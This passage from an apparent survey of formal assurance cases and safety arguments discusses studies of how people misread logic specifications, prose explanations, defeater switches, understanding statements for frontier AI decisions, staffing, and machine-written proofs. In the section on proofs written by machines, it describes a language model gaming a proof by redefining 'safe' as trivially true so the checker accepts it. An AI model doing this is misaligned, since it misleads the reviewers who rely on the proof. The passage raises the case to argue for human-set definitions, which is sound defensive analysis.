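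Basir, Denney and Fischer generated diagrams from proofs and found the diagrams too detailed. The boxes were at first filled with expressions such as `has_unit(J, ang_vel)`. A year later they put more English around the formulas, and one box read "Formal proof that Quat4::quat(NED, Body) holds for Fc.cpp". Graydon points out that this text isn't a claim, because it can't be true or false.

Haley and colleagues had industrial partners who wanted to skip the formal part, but this is weaker evidence for the objection because those partners may have been able to read it.

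### Capture the flag

Researchers often describe formal specifications, which state in logic what a system must do, as easy for people to interpret. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers that made such claims about temporal logic, none of which had tested the claim on anyone besides their own authors.

Siu and colleagues tested this with signal temporal logic (STL), which adds measured quantities and time limits to the kind of logic used for the drone. For example, `G[470,491](z < 1.69)` means that z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. The 62 participants included members of the public and researchers in formal methods. Each saw 30 starting positions in a simple game of capture the flag, together with a specification of the plans the blue team could follow. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some plan could meet it and still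 lose, or no plan could meet it.

The average score was 45 per cent. Half the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect people found one winning plan and stopped looking. A safety reviewer who did this would approve systems that can fail.

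Participants who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 in the "familiar" group were about as confident when wrong as when right. Siu and colleagues presented some specifications as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy.

### Misreading "until"

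*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied people who had already learned linear temporal logic, the logic used in the drone example. The project began after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing the logic at a research talk, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. The table shows how often participants made errors when translating between formulas and English.

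| Participants | Errors in putting a formula into English | Errors in writing a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

Most of the researchers worked in formal methods. Greenman and colleagues deliberately kept questions that earlier students had gotten wrong, so these rates probably overstate how often people misread ordinary formulas.

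Half of the 57 students forgot that "x until y" requires y to happen eventually. Somebody with this misconception would think the drone formula allows the drone to hover beside a mast forever. Another common mistake was to read "if the red light is on now, it will be on three steps later" as applying at every moment. Without `G`, the formula applies only to the first moment.

### Specifications and assurance arguments

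The low capture-the-flag scores are a reason to doubt that people can read formulas, but they are also a reason to distrust human reviewers, as Rushby does. Participants had to work out whether a conclusion followed, and a program can do that if somebody has also formalised the rules of the game. Even with a proof checker, people still have to judge the axioms, and to do that they need to know what each axiom means. The errors in the middle column of the table are therefore more relevant than the capture-the-flag scores.

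Rushby's hazard argument should be easier to read than temporal logic, since it consists mostly of "if", "and" and "every". But readers make mistakes even with simple logic. Siu and colleagues describe a study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer in which students taking a course on Z, an older specification language, recognised symbols correctly 89 per cent of the time and interpreted implications correctly 79 per cent of the time. In earlier experiments, Vinter and colleagues found that computer scientists trained in Z fell back on everyday reasoning when the formulas mentioned things in the real world. Assurance arguments mention such things throughout, so a reader who sees `handles(system, H2)` may forget that the symbol is uninterpreted and give it the English meaning of "handles".

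None of these experiments used an assurance argument. The participants also spent minutes on each question, whereas an assessor may spend months on a system and can ask its designers what they meant. For similar reasons, Siu and colleagues decline to apply their figures directly to real robots.

The experiments also don't show that people would do better with an ordinary English argument. The English that Siu and colleagues used was a line-by-line translation of the formulas, which is quite different from prose written to explain something. English descriptions can also be incomplete. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025), people who described in their own words how objects should be arranged often left out part of what they wanted. Graydon's proposed reading experiment would directly compare formal arguments with ordinary English ones.

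### Prose beside the formulas

An obvious remedy is to print an English explanation next to each formula. *Position* (2026) restates the classical view that formal specifications should complement natural-language descriptions. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested a version of this remedy on 86 Python programmers. Each programmer saw ten short functions, each with an assertion written by a language model, and judged whether the assertion was correct. An assertion is a line of code that states a condition the function's result must meet. Only some of the assertions came with an English comment.

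The programmers recognised 74 per cent of the correct assertions but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. One function returned the numbers that two lists have in common, without repeats. The incorrect assertion for it did not remove the repeats, so given the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it compared the right answer, [1], with [1, 1] and reported an error. Only 10 per cent of the programmers who saw this assertion realised that it was wrong.

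Comments did not significantly improve accuracy, even when they matched the assertion exactly. Programmers who saw a comment that left out a condition were less accurate than those who saw an exact comment, and more confident than those who saw no comment. Such a comment would be easy to write in a safety case. For example, "The fault tree analysis shows that H2 is mitigated" sounds like a fair summary of Rushby's mitigation rule, but it omits the condition about software integrity.

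All the participants could read code, so the study gives little evidence about our plant manager, who can't check the formula whatever is printed beside it. She can judge the argument only from the English, and has to rely on someone else to have checked that it matches the formula.

### When the two versions disagree

When an argument is kept in both prose and formal versions, it may be unclear which is authoritative if they differ. For example, a regulator might lower the tolerable probability of a catastrophic hazard from one in a million to one in ten million. If an engineer updates the prose but forgets to update the axiom `max_prob(catastrophic) = 1/1000000`, PVS will still prove that the system is safe under the old limit.

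If the formal and prose versions of an argument differ and the formal one takes precedence, an assessor who read the prose has approved a stricter case than the one in force. If the prose takes precedence, the proof no longer applies to the argument being made. Rushby wrote in 2010 that he did not want to replace GSN or other reader-friendly methods, but Graydon found it unclear whether he meant engineers to maintain both versions.

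A program can't determine whether a formal argument and its English version match by comparing the two. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that only the author knows what an English sentence was meant to allow. Isabelle/SACM reduces the risk of a mismatch by rechecking the theorems that a document links to, but the English around a link can still go out of date.

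It may be best to give neither version precedence. A team could treat any disagreement between them as a defeater and consider the affected claim unsupported until somebody resolves it. This is safe but takes a lot of work, since somebody who can read both versions has to compare them after every change.

Another approach is to write only one version, in a controlled natural language, so that no two versions can disagree. This is a restricted form of English with fixed grammar, which people can read and a program may be able to analyse. *Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification* (2026) presents it as a compromise for customers who can't read a formal specification and so can't validate it. But the English versions in the capture-the-flag experiment did not help people judge the specifications, and readers may assume that words in a sentence that looks like ordinary English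 have their ordinary meanings.

### Collapsible views and generated explanations

Denney, Pai and Whiteside designed "hicases", safety cases in which readers can collapse or expand parts of the argument on screen. This could help our manager find the branch about overpressure, but she would still have to understand what is in it. One box in their example says that an output "has property desired(aileron)" and then repeats this as a formula. The only specific benefit they claimed for formalising the diagram's syntax was that it made the display and editing tools possible. When a branch is collapsed, the reader also has to rely on the summary in its top box, and would find it harder to notice if that summary were misleading.

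Software can also generate explanations from the formal version. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) describes translating signal temporal logic into English as far easier than the reverse, and the people Greenman and colleagues tested also made fewer errors when translating into English. Regenerating the English after every change makes an outdated explanation less likely. Readers still have to notice bad axioms themselves, because a faithful explanation reproduces them.

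Explaining a whole proof is harder than explaining a formula. Basir, Denney and Fischer chose natural deduction, which proceeds by small steps such as modus ponens, because they thought it was closer to human reasoning than resolution, the method many automatic provers use. Even so, someone has to decide which steps a reader doesn't need.

Readers' opinions of an explanation are a poor test of it. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students trained in a specification language rated machine-generated specifications about as helpful for understanding programs as the reference specifications. Those ratings don't show whether the students would have spotted a wrong specification. The capture-the-flag players preferred English, but it did not improve their scores.

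### Turning off a premise

Rushby thinks an assurance case has to serve communication as well as reasoning, and that people understand a case better by experimenting with it than by just reading it. He also wants reviewers to challenge it, because people tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. His "what-if" exploration relies on the switches he attached to the premises of his second formal version.

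Rushby explains how to switch premises off with an example about a bird called Tweety. From "Tweety is a bird" and "birds can fly", a program concludes that Tweety can fly. Rushby rewrites each premise `p` as `NOT d IMPLIES p`, where `d` is true if that premise has a defeater. The second premise becomes "unless there is a defeater about flying, birds can fly". While every `d` is false, the conclusion follows as before. A reviewer who remembers that penguins can't fly sets the defeater about flying to true. The program can then no longer derive that Tweety can fly, and the reviewer can add a premise about penguins.

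The method also works backwards. A reviewer can assert that Tweety is a bird that can't fly and use the solver to find which premises would have to be false. In a safety case, a reviewer could suppose that the system is unsafe and find which assumptions might be false.

This would answer the plant manager's question fairly well. If she turns off the premise about monthly tests, the proof of `safe` fails, and she learns that the case depends on those tests. She can do this without reading the proof, but she has to find the right switch, so somebody must have labelled it in words she understands.

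Switching off premises to see whether the proof still succeeds can also mislead a reader. If every premise is necessary, switching off any one of them makes the proof fail, so a minor assumption looks as important as a major one. If two separate tests each support the same claim, the reader can switch off either and the proof will still succeed, although the claim now has less support. This method also can't show whether testing every six weeks would be good enough. Graydon notes that assessors can already see what depends on an item of evidence by tracing a path through a GSN or CAE diagram. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods.

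When a proof fails, a solver may return a counterexample, which could be the most useful output for people who don't read logic. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a system based on a similar idea. People who can't write a temporal formula may still be able to say whether a particular behaviour is acceptable, so the system shows them examples and eliminates the formulas that conflict with their answers. Similarly, an operator shown a counterexample in which a sensor has been broken for ten weeks could judge whether that might happen at her plant.

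Some indirect evidence suggests that examples would help. Kaufman and Murali asked ten more programmers to think aloud. The programmers judged an assertion wrong in 29 cases, and in 18 of these they worked through an example that broke it, but usually to confirm a suspicion they already had. A solver could supply the example before anyone was suspicious. Siu and colleagues also recommend showing examples alongside specifications, but they have not tested this.

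### Testing the decision-maker

All these remedies change what the reader sees. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose to examine the reader instead. They argue that a good safety case used to be sufficient evidence that its writers understood the system, but that teams now work under more time pressure and AI can generate documents that seem coherent even if nobody understands them. They also warn that a case can become coherent because its writers left out awkward facts or drew the boundary of the system too narrowly. A proof checker could accept such a case.

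Their method asks the decision-maker to write a Personal Understanding Statement, a small assurance case whose top-level claim is that her understanding is sufficient for this decision. She has to show that she understands the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision and its consequences, and the reasons for considering this decision rather than an alternative. For each, she has to demonstrate five abilities. The examples in the table apply these abilities to Rushby's hazard argument.

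| Ability | What she should be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Trace why the main claims follow from the evidence | Say why the case needs a complete hazard list |
| Explain | Give the argument in her own words | Describe the mitigation rule to an operator without the formula |
| Predict | Say what would happen if something changed | Say which claims fail if H2 turns out to be twice as likely |
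| Challenge | Raise plausible objections | Ask whether H2 and H3 could occur together |
| Revise | Say how the case would have to change to support the decision | Say what new evidence the Arctic would require |

Barrett and colleagues suggest tests that make passive agreement difficult. A reader might have to turn part of the structured argument into a narrative, defend the case without help from AI, or respond to plausible AI output that contains a logical flaw. An assessor could also ask her to predict which claims will fail before she turns off a premise with one of Rushby's switches.

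The person deciding on the case doesn't have to understand everything herself. In her statement, she separates what she can reconstruct and defend from what she accepts on somebody else's authority, and she has to justify that trust. A manager who can't read PVS could accept the proof on this basis if she knows what it contributes to the case and an independent expert has examined the axioms. She also lists what she doesn't understand and records whether her decision depends on understanding each item. She probably doesn't need to understand how PVS searches for a proof. If she doesn't understand why anyone believes the hazard list is complete, she has to find out, justify relying on somebody who knows, or decline to decide.

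Four people tried the method over 12 weeks, with support from the project leader and the method's developer. They played roles at a fictional company that wanted an AI coding agent to write software for robots working alongside people. Writing the statements forced team members to admit gaps in their understanding of a case they had helped to build. They devised tests for all five abilities but have not yet given them to anyone, so we don't know whether the tests can distinguish a decision-maker who understands a case from one who has only learned to talk about it. They also do not settle what should justify trust when a chief executive relies on a chief technology officer, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers.

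## Who can write and review the formal version

For a chief executive to accept a machine-checked safety argument on her engineers' word, one of those engineers must write the formulas and somebody else must review them. Rushby could write his hazard example alone because he knew PVS well and the example contains almost no information about the system. On a real project, the work consists of several jobs, which the table illustrates with the plant whose operators test a pressure sensor every month.

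| Job | Knowledge of logic | Knowledge of the system | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the predicates | A lot | A lot | Decide whether `tested` describes a sensor or a sensor on a particular date |
| Writing the axioms | A lot | A lot | State that operators test every pressure sensor monthly |
| Producing the proof | Little with a push-button prover, a lot with an interactive one | Little | Run the solver and read the result |
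| Judging the axioms | Enough to read them correctly | A lot | Find out whether operators really test every sensor |
| Updating the case | A lot | A lot | Work out which axioms a new type of sensor affects |

Only the proof can be left to somebody who knows little about the plant. Suppose a plant engineer who has learned some logic writes the axiom about monthly tests like this:

`FORALL x: sensor(x) AND tested_monthly(x)`

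The formula means that everything in the plant, including the pumps, is a sensor that operators test monthly. A logician would see the mistake at once and replace `AND` with `IMPLIES`. But the logician may not know that two backup sensors are sealed inside a vessel that nobody can open while the plant is running. That makes the corrected axiom false too, and PVS would accept either version.

A logician and an engineer could share the job if they can understand each other. The logician knows that `FORALL` allows no exceptions, so she can ask the engineer whether "every sensor" includes the backups. The Kanagawa project had people with each kind of knowledge, but neither group could write realistic formal cases. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (Brugger, Denis and Müller, 2025) analysed interviews with 29 people who prove programs correct, and 15 of them found it hard to communicate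 with people outside their specialism. One said that you either ask colleagues to trust you or "lay out all the issues".

### The supply of assurance-case staff

People who can write a good assurance case in ordinary language are already hard to find. For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018) interviewed nine people with 6 to 25 years in safety-critical systems, including two assessors from a US federal certifying agency. The interviewees thought the diagrams were easy to read but that writing a convincing argument took special skills and considerable experience. They rated this the third most important of seven challenges, after navigating a large case and managing changes. Companies in sensitive industries rarely share their cases, so newcomers have few real examples to learn from.

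Cheng and colleagues invited 45 people but only nine took part, so their study can't show how large the shortage is. Later interviews by Diemert and colleagues suggest a similar problem, though they concern methods for assessing confidence in a case. Twelve of the 19 practitioners complained of inadequate guidance or training materials, and one pointed out that standard courses in systems and software engineering don't usually cover assurance cases.

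People from this group would have to write the formal version, and they would need to know logic as well. Someone else would have to review it, so a company with only one person who understands both the logic and the system would still lack a reviewer.

### Training in formal methods

Surveys of formal-methods specialists, who work mostly on software and hardware, also find that training is a major obstacle. *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, by Garavel and colleagues, asked 130 experts what prevents industry from using these methods more widely and let them choose up to 12 of 18 answers.

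| Obstacle | Experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Engineers have too little training in formal methods | 71.5% |
| Academic tools have limitations and lack professional maintenance | 66.9% |
| Formal methods take a lot of effort to learn | 63.8% |
| Developers do not want to work differently | 62.3% |
| Formal methods do not fit well into standard certification processes | 46.9% |
| Formal methods cost too much for no immediate benefit | 26.9% |
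| Other approaches to software quality work better | 13.1% |

The respondents had made careers in formal methods, so they may have found it easier to blame engineers' training than the methods. But two thirds agreed that academic researchers in their own field put too little effort into making tools usable and robust, and one expert complained that teaching in the subject "frightens off students".

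Gleirscher and Marmsoler surveyed 216 people for *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (2018). Respondents considered skills and education the second toughest challenge in using formal methods, after scaling them up to large systems. Those who had never used formal methods in practice worried more about skills than those who had, but many of the inexperienced respondents were students.

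More recent evidence suggests that little has changed. Of the 29 people interviewed by Brugger and colleagues, 19 said verification requires a lot of expertise, and nine thought it requires a different way of thinking from ordinary programming. More than half of the 29 had helped to develop the tools they used, so a safety engineer using a prover for the first time would probably find it harder still. *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)*, a January 2026 paper on bringing such tools to a military project, repeats the top four obstacles from the 2020 survey. It adds that the tools often have incomplete documentation and use different terms, which makes their results hard to compare.

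These studies concern proofs about programs, and not all of the difficulty carries over to assurance arguments. Twelve of the 29 interviewees named the proof itself as one of the hardest parts, but the proofs in a safety argument should be much easier. Other complaints do carry over. Some interviewees found writing the specification to be the bottleneck, because they had to get somebody's intention "out of the head" and into a precise form. Eleven thought verification was practical only with well-defined requirements. Engineers can often define what a sorting function should do, but "acceptably safe" is much harder to define.

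The shortage may also be partly a result of low demand, since companies have little reason to train people for work that regulators don't ask for. Gleirscher and Marmsoler found that regulators were only a minor reason why people used formal methods, and noted that standards did not require them even for the most critical software.

### Assessors and regulators

An assessor who reviews a formal argument doesn't have to find the proof, but must be able to read the axioms and know which of the prover's guarantees to trust. *Study on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* (Davis, 2013) surveyed 31 people in American aerospace. Twenty of them mentioned education as a barrier, making it the most common theme. Some wanted training in how to evaluate formal evidence for certification. Respondents also reported that certification authorities were unfamiliar with the techniques,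 were reluctant to change, and gave no credit for using them. Some doubted whether a certificate based on formal analysis would stand up in court.

Only one of the survey's 31 respondents worked for the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies civil aircraft in the United States. Most of the others worked for contractors, so the survey is better evidence of how industry saw the regulators than of what the regulators could do.

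Regulators can build up this expertise if they decide to ask for formal evidence. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, has done so for the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. With the research institute Inria, it published *Requirements on the Use of Coq in the Context of Common Criteria* (2021). Coq, since renamed Rocq, is a proof assistant based on type theory, as Agda is. The rules give evaluators a procedure to follow:

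- They have Coq list every assumption that the main theorems rely on without proof.
- They recheck the compiled files with a separate, smaller program. If it finds an inconsistency, that part of the evaluation fails.
- They check that the developers have not used the commands that let an author skip a proof and carry on as if it were complete.
- They check that the developers have shown their hypotheses to be free of contradiction.

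The last rule is the most relevant to assurance arguments, which depend heavily on hypotheses about the world. ANSSI explains it with a system of capabilities, digital permits for certain actions. The developers assume that two capabilities can be merged into one that permits exactly the actions that at least one of the originals permitted. To show that this assumption is consistent, they interpret capabilities and actions as whole numbers. A capability permits every action with a number no higher than its own, and merging two capabilities gives the larger number. For example, merging capabilities 3 and 7 gives 7, which permits action 5, as the original 7 did, but not action 9, which neither original permitted.

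The hypotheses are true of these numbers, so they cannot contradict one another. But the evaluator learns nothing about the product from the example, and ANSSI says the model need not resemble it. Somebody who knows the product still has to judge whether its capabilities merge in this way.

ANSSI also warns about types that are accidentally empty. Its example defines a tree that can only be built from two smaller trees, so there is no way to build the first one. Any claim about every tree is then true, because no trees exist. If an engineer made the same mistake when defining hazards, a proof that the system handles every hazard could be valid only because the definition allows no hazards. An evaluator has to know enough Coq to notice this, and ANSSI's rules assume that readers are familiar with Coq.

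Companies that must meet such requirements can hire specialists. CLEARSY's *Common Criteria standard* (2026) describes how the firm writes formal models for microelectronics companies seeking certification at EAL6, one of the standard's highest levels. This is a vendor's account of its own business, but it suggests that a requirement can create a market for the skills. The models cover less than most safety cases do. They have to show that a product follows a stated security policy, whereas a safety case also has to support claims about how operators behave and whether anyone has missed a hazard.

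### Twenty person-years for a kernel

People who doubt that formal methods are affordable often point to seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that controls access to a computer's hardware). In 2009, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues reported proving about 8,700 lines of its C code correct against a specification. The proof took about 20 person-years, with 11 spent on work specific to seL4 and the rest mostly on tools and libraries. Few companies would consider formalising a safety case if it took comparable effort.

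The comparison is misleading because most of the effort on seL4 went into difficult proofs about how the code behaves. If Rushby is right that safety arguments are large but simple, the main work would be writing the axioms and getting people to agree on them. If an industrial case had 500 nodes, each needing one formula, and a safety engineer and a logician spent an hour together on each, the work would take 1,000 person-hours, or a little over half a person-year. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a first draft could take far less effort than seL4.

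The total is hard to predict because some axioms would take much longer than an hour. Reviewers might debate for weeks whether the hazard analysis was good enough to justify assuming that the list is complete, and still disagree. Much of that debate ought to happen in an informal review as well, so it would be unfair to attribute all of the time to formalisation. A useful estimate would measure the extra time people spend because the argument is in logic, as Graydon proposed. We can infer very little about that extra time from the cost of verifying a kernel.

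### Proofs written by machines

Language models are reducing the labour of writing proofs. In an early demonstration, Google DeepMind reported in July 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, another proof assistant, after people had translated the problems into Lean by hand. Eight of the interviewees in the study by Brugger and colleagues hoped AI would help write specifications or proofs, and one thought it could "change the cost-benefit landscape".

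ANSSI explains that Coq separates finding a proof from checking it. A small core program called the kernel checks every proof, so a mistake in the search should not lead Coq to accept a false theorem. A reviewer therefore does not have to trust the proof's author, whether that is a student, a search program or a language model.

However, a machine can also make a proof succeed by changing what it has to prove. Suppose an engineer gives a model a file of formulas and asks it to prove `safe(system)`. The model could add an axiom that the system is safe, but a reviewer would see it in the list of assumptions. If the model instead defines `safe` as true of everything, the proof takes one step and needs no assumptions. The kernel would accept it, because the statement follows from the definition. ANSSI tells evaluators to list assumptions, but it also says that somebody should check new definitions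 against what the developers intended. A sensible precaution is for people to set the definitions, the axioms and the top-level claim, and to let the machine write only the proof.

For an argument like Rushby's, machine-written proofs save little effort, because a solver can already find the proofs. They could help more with a system such as Agda, where people write most of the proofs themselves. The experts in the Kanagawa project might have got further if a machine had written the proofs, although someone would still have had to choose the vocabulary and decide whether the axioms were true. Language models can also draft axioms from prose, but a reviewer then also has to check that the axioms match the prose.

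### Keeping the formal version up to date

The evidence on how hard proofs are to maintain seems contradictory. Gleirscher and Marmsoler found that respondents considered this the least difficult of the challenges they rated. But 12 of the 29 people in Brugger and colleagues' study raised it as a problem, and eight complained that small changes could break unrelated proofs. The difference may be partly because Gleirscher and Marmsoler asked about many kinds of formal methods. Their respondents who used theorem provers were among the most likely to call maintenance a tough challenge, while those who used model checkers, which are more automatic, were less worried.

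A push-button prover should make it easy to rerun the proof of a safety argument. The greater danger is that the proof will succeed when it should not. Suppose reviewers have accepted the hazard report in Rushby's example, so `good_doc(hazard_doc)` is among the axioms. A year later, the engineers replace the report with a new edition the reviewers have not read. The name `hazard_doc` now refers to the new edition, but the old approval is still in the file, and PVS will still use it. A tool could prevent this by attaching each approval to a particular edition and withdrawing it when the document changes. It would then have to prompt somebody to review the new edition.

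Changes to the system raise harder questions. If the plant replaces its pressure sensors with ones that test themselves, somebody has to decide whether to delete or rewrite the axiom about monthly tests, and work out which other axioms relied on an operator looking at the sensor. Only someone who understands both the formulas and the plant can do this. A case may have to last for decades, and the people who wrote it will not all stay. Davis's respondents counted changes in personnel among the barriers to formal methods in aerospace.

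### Courses and easier tools

Davis distinguishes three levels of education: general awareness, the ability to use the methods, and expertise. Her respondents' suggestions included undergraduate teaching, courses for working engineers, and requiring formal methods in new contracts. Assurance cases would need a similar mix, but most of the people involved would have to read formulas rather than write them. Reading is probably easier to teach, since the people Greenman and colleagues tested made fewer errors reading formulas than writing them. But they still misread formulas so often that an assessor who misread axioms at the same rate would be a poor safeguard.

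Another approach is to make the tools easier to use. The American defence research agency DARPA has a programme called PROVERS, which aims to let ordinary software developers use formal tools without becoming experts in them. PROVERS deals with software, so its success would not show that safety engineers could formalise an argument about a whole plant. The people Brugger and colleagues interviewed wanted tools that fit engineers' existing ways of working and produce counterexamples when a proof fails. Both would be useful for assurance arguments. A tool could also help catch the engineer's mistake with `AND` by displaying the formula's consequences in English, starting with "every pump is a sensor". It could not correct the axiom about the sealed backups unless someone had entered the fact that they exist.

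## Choosing how much of the argument to formalise

A team can formalise part of its argument even if nobody on the team knows both logic and the system. It could define the most important words, limit the kinds of step allowed in the argument, or give one branch to a solver and leave the rest in English. The title of a 2020 paper by Viger, Salay and colleagues, *Just Enough Formality in Assurance Argument Structures*, describes this aim. The table lists the main methods from least to most formal, and a team can use different ones in different parts of a case.

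| Method | What people write | What software can check |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled vocabulary | English claims made from defined terms | Whether each term has a definition and suits its place in the sentence |
| Natural Language Deductivism | English claims, with a side-claim for each step | Whether any step lacks a side-claim or evidence |
| Formal patterns | Templates for diagrams, with blanks to fill in | Whether the diagram fits the template |
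| Questions from a formal reading of GSN | An ordinary GSN diagram | Nothing, because people answer the questions |
| CLARISSA | English claims, each labelled with its object, property and environment | Unresolved doubts, and any conflict or gap that a rule describes |
| Formal outer argument | Formulas for the main argument, English for the reasons behind its premises | Whether the conclusion follows from the premises |
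| Generated argument | A model of the system, and rules for arguing about it | Whether the rules establish the claim for this model |

In Rushby's PVS proof every claim was a formula, which puts it near the bottom of the table.

### Defining the words

Attwood, Conmy and Kelly (2014) note in *The Use of Controlled Vocabularies and Structured Expressions* that less than 10 per cent of the community standard for GSN is about language. They propose writing claims with a controlled vocabulary, a dictionary that gives each technical term one definition and lists relationships between terms, such as "safety measure mitigates fault".

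One example is an invented anti-lock braking system. Its software uses the speed of each wheel to calculate how much hydraulic pressure to apply, and a wrong answer could make the car skid. One template for a claim is "[fault] is adequately mitigated by [measure]", which the writer fills in with "ABS processor calculation bug" and "range detection". A program that has the vocabulary could offer only faults for the first blank and only measures for the second.

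The vocabulary supplied "mitigates", but Attwood and colleagues added "adequately" themselves because the argument needs a judgement about whether the measure is good enough. If range detection only rejects pressures outside plausible limits, it will miss a bug that produces a plausible but wrong figure. A reviewer has to think of this, since the sentence obeys the vocabulary whether or not the measure is adequate.

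The method is most useful when companies want to reuse one another's claims. Suppose a manufacturer has developed software to SIL 4, the highest safety integrity level in the industrial standard IEC 61508, and now wants to sell it for aircraft, where the highest level is DAL A. Both are levels of criticality, but the SIL claim lacks information that the aircraft case would need. Attwood and colleagues compared the vocabularies of the two standards and found that a SIL belongs to a safety function, while a DAL belongs to a piece of software and takes into account how its makers designed it.

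Each company in a long supply chain also uses words in its own way. *Controlled Expression for Assurance Case Development* (Attwood and Kelly, 2015) addresses this problem. A small team that writes a whole case itself has less to gain from a defined vocabulary, and might define only the few words that the argument depends on. In 2014 the software for building and using such vocabularies was still at an early stage.

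### Steps in English with stated side-claims

Natural Language Deductivism, as Barrett and colleagues use it, keeps every claim in English but limits each deductive step to joining the subclaims and applying a stated side-claim. They take this from Assurance 2.0, which allows only five kinds of step. Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues (2023), in *CLARISSA*, describe them:

- Concretion makes a vague claim measurable, for example by replacing "is correct" with "satisfies DO-178C".
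- Substitution supports a claim with a similar one about another object or another property.
- Decomposition argues from the parts to the whole.
- Calculation works out one value from others.
- Evidence incorporation goes from the evidence to a claim about what somebody measured, and from there to a claim that the argument can use.

Adelard's editor for assurance cases, ASCE, reports steps that lack a side-claim and claims that lack evidence. People judge everything else. The example about taking an AI system offline within seven days shows how much can depend on a side-claim. With invented limits for the three activities, the subclaims could be:

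1. Monitoring detects the new type of attack within 3 days.
2. Staff revise the safety case within the next 2 days.
3. The emergency protocol takes the system offline within 2 days.

The limits add up to exactly 7 days, so the conclusion holds only if no time passes between activities. The side-claim rules out any delay. If the people who revise the safety case need a day to hand over to the people who run the protocol, each activity can still finish within its limit, but the system may not go offline until day 8. A reviewer who knows about the handover should attach a defeater to the side-claim. The company could then speed up one of the activities, remove the handover, or claim 8 days instead of 7.

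This step is really a calculation, and we could write it as a formula:

```
( monitor <= 3 AND revise <= 2 AND shutdown <= 2 AND gaps = 0 )
IMPLIES monitor + revise + shutdown + gaps <= 7
```

A solver can prove this by arithmetic, without any axioms about the company. If we delete `gaps = 0`, it will find a counterexample in which each activity takes as long as its limit allows and `gaps` is 1. In the English version, the addition is only implicit in the side-claim. Suppose a new protocol takes 3 days, and the author updates the third subclaim but leaves the side-claim as "if all three subclaims hold, the 7-day claim holds". The step still has the right form, but the limits now add up to 8 days. Steps that involve arithmetic are therefore good places for a few formulas, even when the rest of the case is in English.

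Barrett and colleagues warn that circular arguments and ambiguous words can still get through, and their own example may contain an ambiguity. In another branch, they argue that the harm over seven days would stay below $1 billion, because no earlier attack of a new type cost more than that in the seven days after its detection. But the seven days in their claim include the time it takes to detect the attack, while the historical figures leave out any losses before detection. Defining a term for each period would make the mismatch easier to see.

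Assurance 2.0 also uses the word "sound" more loosely than logicians do. It calls an argument sound when the argument is valid and reviewers attest that the evidence for each claim is weighty enough, that no credible new information would overturn the justification for any step, and that the remaining risks are negligible. An argument could be sound in this sense and still have a false conclusion, because even conscientious reviewers could be wrong, for instance if staff ignore a protocol that worked in every test.

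Small doubts about individual components also add up. Barrett and colleagues calculated that a fragment of their case with seven components would need 99.3 per cent confidence in each to give 95 per cent confidence in the conclusion. If reviewers were 95 per cent confident in each component, multiplying the figures would give about 70 per cent. An executive who hears that a case is sound should ask what threshold the reviewers used and how many components had to meet it.

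Even so, this method requires no training in logic, and managers can still read the case. It seems a reasonable minimum for a team that does not intend to write formulas.

### Patterns that software can fill in

An argument about a whole system brings together the results of safety analysis, requirements, design and verification, as Denney and Pai (2022) observe in *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*. Large parts of such an argument repeat the same structure, which engineers can capture in a pattern. In 2013, Denney and Pai proposed a formal basis for patterns so that software could work with them.

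A pattern by Hawkins and Kelly, which Attwood and colleagues reproduce, is typical. Its top claim is that a piece of software is acceptably safe to operate within a system, with blanks for the names of both. Below this is one branch for each hazard the software could contribute to, and each branch has one claim for each way the software could do so. With four hazards and three contributions to each, the finished diagram contains 12 of these claims. If someone adds a fifth hazard, a program can create the new branch or report that it is missing, whereas an engineer who copies boxes by hand may overlook it.

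A program needs exact rules for details that people normally settle by common sense. For example, somebody has to decide whether "one branch for every hazard" allows an empty list. If it does, running the program before anyone has entered the hazards will produce an argument that looks complete but has no branches.

Reviewers still have to judge whether the pattern suits the system and whether its claims are true. Hawkins and Kelly's pattern assumes that the team has correctly identified every system hazard, and a program will copy that assumption into each new case without testing it. The effort makes most sense for long lists that change often, or for a company that writes assurance arguments for many similar products and can review the pattern once. Evidence that the benefit exceeds the cost is lacking, as Graydon complained about most of the twenty proposals he surveyed.

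### Logic for the method, questions for the reviewers

A specialist can also use logic to study GSN itself, and give reviewers the results in English. Bandur and McDermid (*Informing Assurance Case Review Through a Formal Interpretation of GSN Core Logic*, 2015) formalised the logical core of the notation to find out what must be true for an argument to be consistent. From these conditions they derived a set of systematic questions, and reviewers must be able to answer yes to all of them before they can believe that an ordinary English argument is consistent.

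In the formal version, the combined context of several claims contains all the definitions and axioms of the separate contexts. This raises the question of whether all the context statements could be true at once. At the plant with the pressure sensors, one branch might assume that operators shut everything down for the monthly test, while another assumes that the sensors monitor the plant without interruption. Each assumption looks harmless on its own, but a reviewer who has to answer the question will compare them.

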